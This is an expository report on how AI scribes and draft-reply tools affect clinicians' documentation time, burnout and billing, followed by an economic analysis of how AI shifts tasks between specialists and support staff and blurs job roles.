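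Some employers hired human scribes to take over typing from doctors. A scribe listens to the visit, in the room or remotely, and writes the note for the doctor to approve. But scribes are costly and hard to recruit in large numbers.

### From conversation to signed note

An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from a recording of the visit. In a pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians asked for the patient's consent and started a recording in a phone app. They stopped it at the end of the visit, and a draft usually appeared in less than a minute, with sections such as the history, examination and plan. They then had to review the draft.

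Speech recognition first turns the recording into a transcript that marks who said what, and a language model then rewrites the transcript as a draft clinical note. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* evaluates a scribe at Singapore General Hospital that used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the second step and could handle conversations that mixed several languages. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, which evaluates a rollout in England, notes that some scribes also draft referrals and letters to patients.

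### Minutes saved in randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of two products, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, at UCLA. Afshar and Baumann (2026) present a University of Wisconsin trial of a third product, Abridge, in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. At Duke University, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) gave every participant two products in turn, as described in *Comparing ambient scribes*. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) covers a small trial in community clinics.

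| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 238 doctors | Either of two scribes, or usual methods, for two months | Nabla: 23 seconds less per note than usual methods. DAX: no clear difference |
| Wisconsin | 66 clinicians | Access from week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial | 22 minutes less per day |
| Duke | 160 clinicians | One scribe against another | 3 minutes less per day with the better one |
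| STREAMLINE | 45 clinicians | DAX or usual methods for three months | 1.4 minutes less per visit among seven heavy users, which could be chance |

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. Doctors in the control group, who had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla accounts for only about 23 seconds of the reduction.

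A saving of 23 seconds per note comes to less than 8 minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes, far below the saving in Wisconsin. Much of the gap probably comes from how often clinicians used the tools. UCLA doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit. In Wisconsin, where participants had to be willing to use the scribe, the median clinician used it for 71% of notes.

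### Evening work

Evening work on records, which American doctors call "pajama time", fell less clearly. The Wisconsin clinicians appeared to save half an hour of it a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. But when Afshar and Baumann removed the highest 3% of daily readings, the saving shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the extreme readings to converting every clinician's time to an eight-hour working day, which counts an hour of evening work after a two-hour clinic as four hours. The result for time spent on notes held in a similar check.

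At Duke, pajama time hardly changed with either product. Rotenstein and colleagues found that pajama time fell by only 3 minutes per 8 scheduled hours. This could be chance, although some of their alternative calculations showed a statistically significant fall. An earlier study of 99 clinicians, reviewed in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), found more after-hours work among DAX users, despite a saving of about 46 seconds per patient.

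### Less exhaustion than the minutes would suggest

Clinicians with AI scribes were less burned out. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% compared with the control group. In Wisconsin, burnout fell by 20%, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%.

Eight or even 22 minutes a day seems too little to explain this. The ten Wisconsin participants who were interviewed described less stress and more attention to the patient. A doctor who doesn't have to type while she listens may find the same visit easier, so her workload can fall even if she saves little time. But everyone knew who had the scribe, and participants who wanted to keep it may have given better scores. Studies with weaker designs also tend to produce striking results. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative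 Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, with no comparison group.

Doctors are no better than civil servants at judging how much time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes a study of 252 doctors in which 86.5% thought an AI scribe reduced their documentation time, but those who thought so were no more likely to have a measured saving. How often they used the scribe was a better predictor, with each additional 10 percentage points of use associated with about 30 seconds less documentation per scheduled hour. If that relationship held up to 100% use, using the scribe for every visit rather than none would save a doctor about 40 minutes in an eight-hour clinic.

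The savings may also vary widely from place to place. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which pools the results of several studies, rates the evidence on documentation time as low certainty because it ranges from a large saving to a moderate increase.

### Errors in the drafts

UCLA doctors said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often as omissions or wrong pronouns. The researchers recorded one mild safety event. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong pronouns because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

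In Wisconsin, an AI judge gave nearly 8,000 notes an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. A study covered in MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) found that human notes may still be better. Neither result shows whether patients come to harm. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call safety the "outstanding and urgent unanswered question" and want researchers to compare patients' outcomes under different note-taking methods.

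Correct drafts can also create work for others. *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (2025) found that doctors spent less time on notes but produced longer ones. The next doctor to see the patient has more to read, like a manager who receives a colleague's AI-written report. In the STREAMLINE trial, however, the heavy users, who had a standard template, ended up with notes about a third shorter, although with seven people this too could be chance.

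### More patients and higher bills

Rotenstein and colleagues also counted visits. They compared 1,809 clinicians who gained access to an AI scribe between 2023 and 2025 with 6,772 who did not, and measured how the gap between the groups changed. Times in the table are in minutes per 8 hours of scheduled patient time.

| Group with access | Documentation | All time in the record | After-hours work | Visits per week |
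|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −16 | −13 | −3 (unclear) | +0.5 |
| Used it for at least half of visits | −27 | −21 | −6 (unclear) | +1.0 |
| Senior doctors | −13 | −8 | No change | +0.2 (unclear) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −28 | −39 | −20 | +1.9 |

Total time in the record fell by less than documentation time, so clinicians seem to have spent a few of the saved minutes on other record work. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that they spent them on messages, test results and checking the notes, but did not measure any of these.

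Extra visits used up more of the saving. A clinician with three eight-hour clinic days a week would save about 40 minutes of record time. If a visit takes half an hour, half an extra visit a week would take up 15 of those minutes. Visits rose by 1.7% relative to clinicians without a scribe, while documentation time fell by 10%, so *e* in the volume formula was only about 0.2. The average clinician did not end up with more documentation in total. She did not necessarily see more patients than before either, because visits fell in both groups over the period, though by less among clinicians with a scribe.

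The study was not randomised, and clinicians at four of the five health systems chose whether to adopt the tool. Those who were about to take on more patients may have been keener to try it. None of the five systems required clinicians to see more patients in return for using it.

Billing also rose in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, one of the same five health systems. It measured billing in relative value units, which US insurers use to set the fee for each service. Doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more units and saw 0.8 more patients a week, and the extra units were worth about $3,044 a year. They also billed 0.04 more units per visit. At 20 visits a week, that would account for 0.8 of the 1.81 units, so a good part of the extra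 revenue probably came from billing more per visit.

Doctors may have provided more care in each visit, or the AI may have recorded work that they used to leave out of their notes. They may also have billed for more care than they provided. Insurers did not reject more of the claims, but Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, warn of a "coding arms race". In one cancer practice they cite, AI scribes raised the number of diagnoses recorded per visit from 3.0 to 4.1. From October 2025 the insurer Cigna began to pay many claims for complex visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly justified the higher level. If doctors' offices contest these decisions, doctors will save time on notes but other staff will spend time on billing disputes.

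### Replies to patients

AI can also draft replies to patients' messages. In an early trial in San Diego in 2023, doctors given AI drafts spent 21.8% longer reading and no less time replying, according to ZME Science's *AI could help physicians better communicate with patients*. They had to read the draft as well as the patient's message, and their replies also got longer.

Later studies mostly found the same trade-off. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports median times from a Dutch hospital where clinicians could start from a draft or write from scratch.

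| How the clinician replied | Time before starting the reply | Time writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Draft, at least a tenth of it kept | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Draft, almost all discarded | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

With a useful draft, clinicians spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds more reading, and the difference in total time was too small to distinguish from chance. The times are medians, so they don't add up exactly. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each row may have differed.

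Drafts add even more reading time when the message needs no answer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. According to TechTarget, the researchers estimated that reading the draft as well as the message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone.

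Suppose a doctor gets 100 messages and replies to 20 of them, taking 90 seconds to write each reply. The writing takes 30 minutes, but reading a draft for every message would add 45, so she would lose time even if the drafts were perfect. She would probably skip many of them, and the New York researchers couldn't tell how many drafts people read. Clinicians responded 7% faster when they had drafts to work from, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The obvious remedy is to draft replies only for messages likely to need one.

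Better models should reduce the editing, but a Dartmouth study from July 2026 suggests that drafts still often lacked clinical context and could add editing work (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026). The researchers compared AI replies with what doctors wrote in 146,000 real conversations. They measured how closely the texts matched, as Shryock (2026) explains in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, but did not measure how long editing took. Differences between the texts may not mean more editing, since a doctor might happily send a draft that differs from what she would have written.

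### Scribes, coders and secretaries

The clearest effect on another role is in Wisconsin, where the health system extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians after the trial and the number using a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann put the cost reduction at $4.4 million. They don't say how many scribes lost their jobs or moved to other work.

Clinicians who switched from a human scribe to an AI one may now do more clerical work. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of 710 emergency visits, in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. They also wrote more of the note themselves with the AI scribe. The study was small and not randomised, but it shows how much the effect of an AI scribe depends on what it replaces. The same software can save time for a doctor who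 used to type her own notes and add work for one who had a human scribe, while the employer saves money in both cases.

Some scribes have kept their specialised role but now mainly check AI drafts instead of writing notes. I.M. Matters (2025), a magazine for internal medicine doctors, describes a programme in Massachusetts in which AI drafts the note and a remote scribe reviews it, finalises it and enters it in the record.

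There is some evidence on how AI changes the notes that medical coders turn into billing codes, but little on how it affects coders' jobs. Professional coders in Wisconsin checked 6,110 notes and scored how well the documentation matched the final billing diagnosis. AI-generated notes averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for human-written notes. A better match could leave coders with fewer queries to resolve, although stricter insurers could add to them. AI scribes that draft letters and referrals could take over some of medical secretaries' typing, but the trials did not measure secretaries' work.

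### Differences from an ordinary office

A doctor can check most of an AI-written note from memory because she was present for the conversation it summarises. A records office clerk who checks a draft refusal has to open the file, and that extra time can cancel the time saved by using AI to write the draft. Checking meeting minutes is more like checking a clinical note, provided the person checking them attended the meeting.

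Visits rose very little, even though doctors' employers earn a fee for each extra one, which should increase the volume of work more than in an office where clerks' letters bring in no money. Appointments limit how fast a doctor's work can grow because each patient needs a booking and a room, whereas a manager can add letters to a clerk's queue the same afternoon.

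## Why tasks move between specialists and other staff

A doctor who replaces a human scribe with an AI one may take back some clerical work, and her employer can still save money. The same can happen in any office where someone can either do a task or hand it to a colleague. Whether the task moves depends on how much faster the specialist is at it and how long the handover takes.

### Practice and coordination

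Adam Smith argued in 1776 that dividing work among specialists makes it more productive, and that the size of the market limits how far the division can go. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), Becker and Murphy put more weight on another limit, the cost of coordinating the specialists.

In their model, all workers start out identical. They become good at a task by practising it, and they have more reason to learn it properly if they will use the skill often. A surgeon who operates every day is therefore more productive than a doctor who operates occasionally. But each extra specialist is one more person who might shirk, hold out for a bigger share or misunderstand a message. Net output per person is

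y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where *n* is the number of specialists who share the work, *B* is what each person produces, *C* is the cost per person of coordinating them, and *H* is general knowledge. The best team size is the one at which another specialist would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

Becker and Murphy note that most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would otherwise have to take the child to several doctors. Some doctors do specialise in diseases that take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer. Similarly, a visitor who brings a wrong bill to a records office may not know whether the mistake is in the file or the accounts, so somebody at the counter has to know a little about both.

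AI could favour narrower jobs by making cases easier to pass on, which lowers *C*, or broader jobs by giving everybody a passable version of the specialist's knowledge, which makes practice matter less. Becker and Murphy expected more knowledge to favour specialists, and pointed out that over 75% of US doctors had specialised by the time they wrote, compared with probably no more than 15% in the 19th century. But they meant knowledge that people have learned, and a clerk can ask a chatbot about the refund rules without learning them.

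Another of their examples may be closer to the case of AI. Some economists take law degrees so that they don't have to coordinate with lawyers, but fewer health economists train as doctors, because a medical degree takes much more time and money. AI reduces the time and money needed to learn just enough of somebody else's job.

### A manager, a clerk and a monthly table

Suppose the manager of the records office needs a table of late replies for head office. The manager costs £60 an hour and would take 40 minutes to make it. A clerk costs £25 an hour and would take 30 minutes, but the manager would spend 10 minutes explaining the task and checking the result.

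| | Manager's time | Clerk's time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager does it, no AI | 40 minutes | None | £40 |
| Clerk does it, no AI | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | £22.50 |
| Manager does it with AI | 15 minutes | None | £15 |
| Clerk does it with AI | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | £13.33 |

Without AI, the manager delegates the table to the clerk. If only the manager has AI, making the table herself costs a third less, and the office spends 15 minutes on it instead of 40. But her own time rises from 10 minutes to 15. With a dozen such tasks a week, she would spend three hours on them instead of two, while the clerk would have six hours free. A survey of the whole office would show a large saving, although the manager would truthfully report that AI had given her more work.

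If the clerk also has AI and takes 8 minutes, delegation is cheaper again and the task stays where it was. The manager should do the task herself only if

her own time < handover time + clerk's time × (25 ÷ 60)

Without AI for the clerk, the right-hand side is 22.5 minutes. With it, the figure is about 13.3.

The handover takes 10 minutes, so if the manager can do the task in less time than that, she should do it herself, however fast the clerk is. Even if AI helps both of them equally, the task moves to the manager once AI cuts their times by more than about 64%, because the handover gets no shorter. Very fast AI therefore tends to leave small tasks with whoever needs the result, unless it shortens the handover too. If it cut the handover to 5 minutes, the clerk with AI could do the job for £8.33.

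A task can also move when the office gains almost nothing. Suppose AI cuts the time the manager needs to make the table only to 22 minutes. Making it herself saves the office 50p but more than doubles the time she spends on it. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) derives the general result that, when technology improves smoothly, the content of jobs can change substantially even though redrawing their boundaries saves little.

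The saving also depends on whether the office can use the clerk's free half hour. If it pays her the same and has no other work for her, its wage bill doesn't change, and the manager has lost five minutes.

### What the example leaves out

If disputed cases are waiting that only the manager can settle, her time could be worth far more than the £60 an hour she is paid. If it is worth more than £150 an hour, she should delegate the table even if she could make it in 15 minutes with AI and the clerk has no AI.

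A task is more disruptive when it interrupts other work. A manager who stops in the middle of a difficult case to spend fifteen minutes on a table may lose her train of thought, and handing the table to a clerk can interrupt them both. But if the clerk is busy until tomorrow, the manager may make the table herself to have it today, even though delegating it would be cheaper.

Quality may suffer too, because the manager makes this table once a month, while the clerk makes similar ones all the time. Giving the task to the manager saves £7.50. If a mistake costs £75 to put right, the saving disappears once her error rate is ten percentage points higher than the clerk's. She may also be slower to notice her mistakes.

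In the example, anybody could do the task from a description, which underrates what clerks know. Olson (1984), in *Impact of Information Technology on Work Organization*, describes an anthropologist's study of an accounting office where even recording purchases took a lot of background knowledge, because exceptions were frequent. A clerk may know that one law firm always quotes the wrong file number, or that a colleague at head office will send a table back if its columns are in the wrong order. An AI tool won't have this information unless somebody has written it down.

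People sometimes keep a task because they know things an assistant would need to be told. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) points out that professionals usually file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. An assistant would have to ask about every receipt, so handing over the claim would take almost as long as filing it.

People also learn from tasks that look routine. In the *Workflows and Automation* model, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output. A clerk who logs every request, for example, learns which ones are likely to end in a dispute. If software fills in the log, she may be slower to spot those requests.

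### Secretaries and office computers

Office computers have moved tasks both to specialists and away from them. The first word processors were expensive, so companies gathered typists into word-processing centres to share them. By 1984, according to Olson, prices were falling, the centres were disappearing and companies were spreading the typing around again. Olson described a further step, in which people write and send their own memos from a computer instead of dictating them to a secretary. Olson thought broader jobs would be better, but acknowledged that there was little evidence on the merits of having one person do both the thinking and the typing.

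In *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*, Newport describes a series of 20 case studies that Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, began in 1985 in departments of five large US corporations. Sassone wanted to measure the benefits of new office computers, so he recorded how much work people did and what level of skill it required. He found that managers and professionals spent a surprisingly large part of their time on work that lower-paid staff could have done. Senior marketing staff in one company spent more than a day a week preparing charts for presentations, and corporate bankers at a large commercial bank spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

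Sassone named several causes, and Newport considers computers a major one. Computers let managers and professionals do administrative tasks that had needed support staff, so companies employed fewer support staff. Sassone calculated that a typical office could produce the same output and save more than 15% of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee a year, by employing more support staff and fewer managers and professionals.

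This seems to contradict the handover example, in which tasks move only when that saves money. Staff cuts could explain the difference. Once the clerk has gone, the manager has nobody to delegate to, so she also does tasks that would have been cheaper to hand over. A company can easily cut too many support posts because its budget lists the clerk's salary but not the cost of the time a manager spends on charts.

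Sassone's figures are suggestive but not conclusive. In Newport's account, Sassone calculated that a reorganised office would save 15%, but did not measure the savings after a reorganisation. The account also doesn't compare the departments with how they worked before they had computers, when senior staff may also have done a lot of junior work. Some tasks are also hard to classify. A routine call to a client takes little skill, but a banker who makes it may hear about the client's next loan.

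Office technology can create specialists as well as remove them. Michaels (2006), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination, and the Demand for Information Processing*, used US census data to track clerks in manufacturing, including secretaries, typists and bookkeepers. Between 1880 and 1910, when telephones, typewriters and better filing systems spread, clerks rose from about 1% of manufacturing workers to over 6%. Their share and their pay relative to other workers then fell between 1960 and 2000, as companies replaced clerks with computers.

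Both changes were larger in industries that employed a wide mix of occupations. Michaels attributes this to clerks' role in processing the information that coordinates other workers. In Becker and Murphy's model, clerks' wages are part of *C*. A computer that does this work more cheaply can therefore eliminate clerical posts while making it worthwhile for others in the company to specialise further. The study covers only manufacturing, and industries with many occupations may differ in other ways, but its results suggest that losing secretaries need not mean less specialisation overall.

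### When AI does the task

In the 1980s, a manager with a word processor still had to type the memo herself. With an AI agent, she explains what she wants and checks the result, much as she would with a clerk. If the agent needs the same 10 minutes of explanation and checking, the table costs £10 plus the price of the software. The clerk's half hour is no longer needed, and the manager spends no more time than before. In that case the senior person isn't doing the junior person's work, so the comparison with the 1980s doesn't hold.

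An AI agent that takes over a clerk's task can add to the manager's workload if it needs more supervision than the clerk did. A clerk who has made the same table for five years needs almost no explanation, and the manager may trust the clerk enough to skip most of the check. If the agent needs 15 minutes of the manager's attention, the manager's workload rises, just as it does when she makes the table herself with AI help. Early chat assistants often needed this much supervision because users had to supply the context each time and check the result. An agent with access to the office's files and past tables should need much less.

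Someone other than the manager can run the agent. According to Gans, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, and can widen it when operating the machine requires the job-holder's knowledge of the context. If a payment system's output looks the same to everybody, the office can give the next step to anyone. If using an agent that drafts replies to angry customers requires knowing the history of each dispute, the person who knows it is likely to take on more of the surrounding work. AI can also change which tasks belong to a job without automating any of them. For example, a good summary of a case lets a second person take it over without rereading the file.

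Agents may also move tasks in blocks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues, in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and show that it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, if AI also does the steps around it. Suppose an agent finds the file, works out a refund and writes the letter. Checking the agent's calculation takes the clerk 6 minutes. She could work out the refund herself in 4, but she would need another 3 to stop the agent, check the file it found and enter her figure. Leaving the whole sequence to the agent and checking its calculation therefore saves her a minute.

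Demirer and colleagues find that existing patterns of automation fit this idea, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. This can blur roles, because a sequence of steps may include work from two roles. If one agent handles a request from the inbox to the invoice, whoever approves the finished case does part of the clerk's job and part of the finance specialist's.

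### Automation that narrows jobs

Automation can also make people more specialised. Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, tested this in a field experiment with supermarket cashiers in Singapore. A cashier normally scans the shopping and then takes the payment. Some shops had installed kiosks where customers paid themselves, so the cashiers at those counters only scanned. Gong and Png rotated cashiers between the two kinds of counter and compared their speed.

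Cashiers scanned more than 10% faster at new counters where they didn't have to take payments. Gong and Png ruled out differences in which customers chose the new counters, and cashiers learning with practice, as causes. They explain the gain by arguing that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. At the ordinary counters, cashiers who scanned faster took longer over the payments. Guo (2025) reports in *How Does Automation Affect Worker Productivity?* that the gains were larger for cashiers who had been slow at the ordinary counters, and attributes the improvement to less switching between tasks.

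The result differs from the usual argument about technology and specialisation. Becker and Murphy expected technology to help specialists coordinate. In *Automation, Specialization, and Productivity*, Gong describes a case in which a machine takes over one of a worker's two tasks, so the worker has no colleague to coordinate with. In the records office, AI could log the requests and leave the clerk to write replies all day, which would narrow her role rather than blur it.

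The experiment also supports the idea that automation makes work more intense. The cashiers put more effort into scanning and lost a regular change of task, though they may not have minded, since constant switching is tiring too. The customers took over part of the cashier's job.

The supermarket result should apply best to office work where AI is reliable enough that people don't have to check its output. A cashier can ignore the kiosk once the customer has moved on, but a clerk may have to check what AI wrote in the log before she can reply. She then switches between checking and writing instead of between logging and writing, and most of the benefit could disappear.

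*Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It models how a firm allocates tasks and finds that, under certain assumptions, better machines increase specialisation in every group of workers.

### Which part of the job AI takes over

Whether a role becomes easier for others to enter depends on which of its tasks AI removes. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose work computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. They measure pay per hour, adjusted for inflation.

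| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost easier tasks, such as recording transactions. Those who remained spent more time on problems that required training, so fewer people could do the job and it paid better. Inventory clerks lost relatively skilled tasks, such as working out prices, and were left with counting and stacking. More people could do that job, and its pay fell.

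Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018, and judged how much expertise a task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. This avoids deciding by hand which tasks are difficult, but an unusual word doesn't always describe a difficult task. The changes in the two clerical jobs may also have other causes. The growth of online shopping probably created many warehouse jobs, and Autor and Thompson accept that employers may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each one got more done.

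The same reasoning gives two possible futures for the finance specialist in the records office, depending on which tasks AI takes over. If AI matches payments to invoices, the specialist is left with disputed refunds and the monthly accounts, which the clerk can't do, so their jobs become more distinct. If AI works out which refunds the rules allow, the remaining task is to explain the decision to the customer, which the clerk can do. Their jobs then overlap more, and the specialist has to compete with lower-paid staff. Computers in the 1980s could do little work like deciding which refunds the rules allow, but current AI can do a good deal of it, so this overlap is more likely than the earlier history suggests.

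Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, use the term "simplification" to mean that AI lowers the skill a person needs for a task. In their model of the US labour market, simplification lets less skilled workers compete for jobs previously closed to them, and it is the main reason AI narrows wage inequality. Administrative occupations such as financial clerks decline sharply in the model. Simplification also slows learning, because people build skills by doing tasks that are hard for them. A clerk who has always let AI work out refunds may never learn the rules well enough to notice when a refund is wrong.

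The size of these effects is very uncertain. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, average wages rise by 28% with moderate progress in AI. The rise shrinks to 0.3% when they add the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers.

AI can also change a job without moving any task to another role. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models a job in which a machine takes over one task and the worker spreads the saved time over the remaining tasks in proportion to the time each already took. The table applies a numerical example from Freund and Mann's 2026 slides to a clerk with a 40-hour week.

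| Task | Before | After AI takes over letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 8 hours | None |
| Counter and telephone | 16 hours | 20 hours |
| Scheduling | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Filing | 12 hours | 15 hours |

The clerk's pay depends on how good she is at each task, weighted by the time it takes. The effect of the new mix is therefore

share of time on the automated task × (average skill at the other tasks − skill at the automated task)

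Skill is measured on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.1 is worth about 10% of pay. If a clerk's skill at letters is 0.5 above her average for the other tasks, she loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or about 10% of her pay. A colleague with the same job title and the same exposure to AI, but whose skill at letters is 0.5 below their average for the other tasks, gains about 10%.

In the 2025 version of Freund and Mann's paper, office workers who specialise in processing information leave for other jobs and earn less. Those who are better with customers or at coordination stay and earn more, and people who had avoided these jobs because of the paperwork move into them. The results for the most exposed jobs are worse in the April 2026 revision, which lets prices adjust throughout the economy. Moderate exposure to AI raises pay on average, but high exposure lowers it. In their June slides, Freund and Mann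 add that some workers whose pay falls stay in their jobs, because AI has also reduced what they could earn in the jobs they would most likely move to.

These results are projections rather than observations. Freund and Mann infer people's skills from the careers of Americans who were young in 1979, and use a language model to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time. They hold total working time fixed, so their results can't show whether anyone ends up with a larger workload. They also don't account for tasks moving between jobs, such as a clerk taking on refunds that someone else used to handle. In their model, two clerks can still have opposite experiences of the same software, even though the boundaries of their job don't change.

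In models where boundaries can move, firms are generally assumed to choose the cheapest arrangement. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, stress that the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. In a real office, some of that cost comes from the organisation's own rules. A clerk may be able to work out a refund with AI, but only the finance specialist's login can issue it, and the clerk's pay grade may exclude decisions about money. Such rules can keep a task where it is long after moving it would be cheaper. How organisations change these rules for AI is mostly unknown. In *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) told students in March that "we know almost nothing about this so far" because research and theory had concentrated on individual workers.

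## Whether job boundaries have shifted so far

People use "blurring" to describe three different things, and each needs different evidence. For example, a records clerk might use an AI assistant to work out a simple refund, which is normally the finance specialist's task. Doing this once, while the specialist is on holiday, shows that she can do the task but changes little. If she does it every week, the two roles have blurred in practice. The boundary between the jobs formally moves only if the office adds refunds to her job description and gives her a login that can issue them.

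| | In the records office | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The clerk can work out a refund with AI | A test in which she does refunds with and without AI |
| Regular practice | She handles simple refunds every week | Several months of records of who completed each refund |
| Formal duties | Her job description includes refunds and her login can issue them | Job descriptions, pay grades and system permissions from before and after |

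There is good evidence that AI has changed what people are able to do, weaker evidence that it has changed what they regularly do, and very little that it has changed their formal duties. A change in one of these need not lead to a change in another. A clerk may be able to process refunds for years without anyone asking her to, and a manager may add refunds to her job description before anyone has checked that she processes them well.

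### What people can do with AI

The best test of ability took place at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for 776 professionals, and the journal version covers 791. A little over half worked in research and development and the rest in commercial roles.

Each person spent a day developing a proposal for their own business unit, such as a new product or a new kind of packaging. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or with a colleague from the other function, and with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with AI also had an hour of training and a list of suggested prompts. Expert evaluators scored each proposal's quality and rated how technical it was, without knowing which group it came from.

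Without AI, research staff who worked alone tended to propose technical ideas, while commercial staff leaned towards marketing. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and the more technical proposals scored no better or worse than the others. People who worked alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Their proposals scored 0.37 standard deviations above those of people working alone without AI, compared with 0.24 for the pairs. For this task, AI could provide much of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed.

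However, many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in what they submitted. If the same model writes most of two proposals, they will probably resemble each other whoever asked for them. A commercial employee with AI could therefore submit a technically balanced proposal without understanding the technical part. Another stage of the day, when participants had to pick the best of their own five ideas, offers some evidence of this. Pairs without AI succeeded about 50% of the time, and people with AI about 37%.

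*The Cybernetic Teammate* also describes AI as a substitute for experience. People who seldom worked on new products did as well alone with AI as pairs without AI that included somebody who regularly did such work. But among people who worked alone without AI, the published average scores were almost the same with or without this experience, so there was hardly any gap for AI to close.

Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, so a company that cares most about its best ideas still has a reason to bring both kinds of specialist together. However, nobody had to make or sell the proposed products. The equivalent in the records office would be a clerk drafting a sensible refund policy, which is easier than deciding real refunds and taking responsibility for mistakes.

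### What developers say they now do

The closest evidence on practice comes from people who make software, not from administrators. In the Berkeley study of a technology company, for example, product designers began to write code. A larger and more recent study, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026), asked software developers at Microsoft in August 2026 whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. The researchers invited 4,000 developers and analysed 331 answers.

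| What the answer described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45% |
| Work that AI had brought within reach | 36.9% |
| New work created by AI, such as directing agents | 12.4% |
| No specific task | 5.7% |

The 36.9% combines two groups. In the first, 24.2% of answers, developers described work that had been beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. Some of this work clearly belongs to another role. One developer who had worked only on the back end, the part of a program that users don't see, could now cover the whole system. Another no longer depended on colleagues for data analysis. But the group also includes people who could now write clearer English, or get through work that would once have taken two engineers. The share who described taking on another role's tasks is therefore below a quarter, though the published categories don't show by how much.

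The other 12.7% described work they could have done before but had put off, which is more relevant to workload than to roles. One developer wrote a program in an hour to make tedious updates to web pages and said it saved 80 hours of manual work, but admitted that nobody would ever have spent those 80 hours. AI had therefore added an hour of work, although the updates may well have been worth it.

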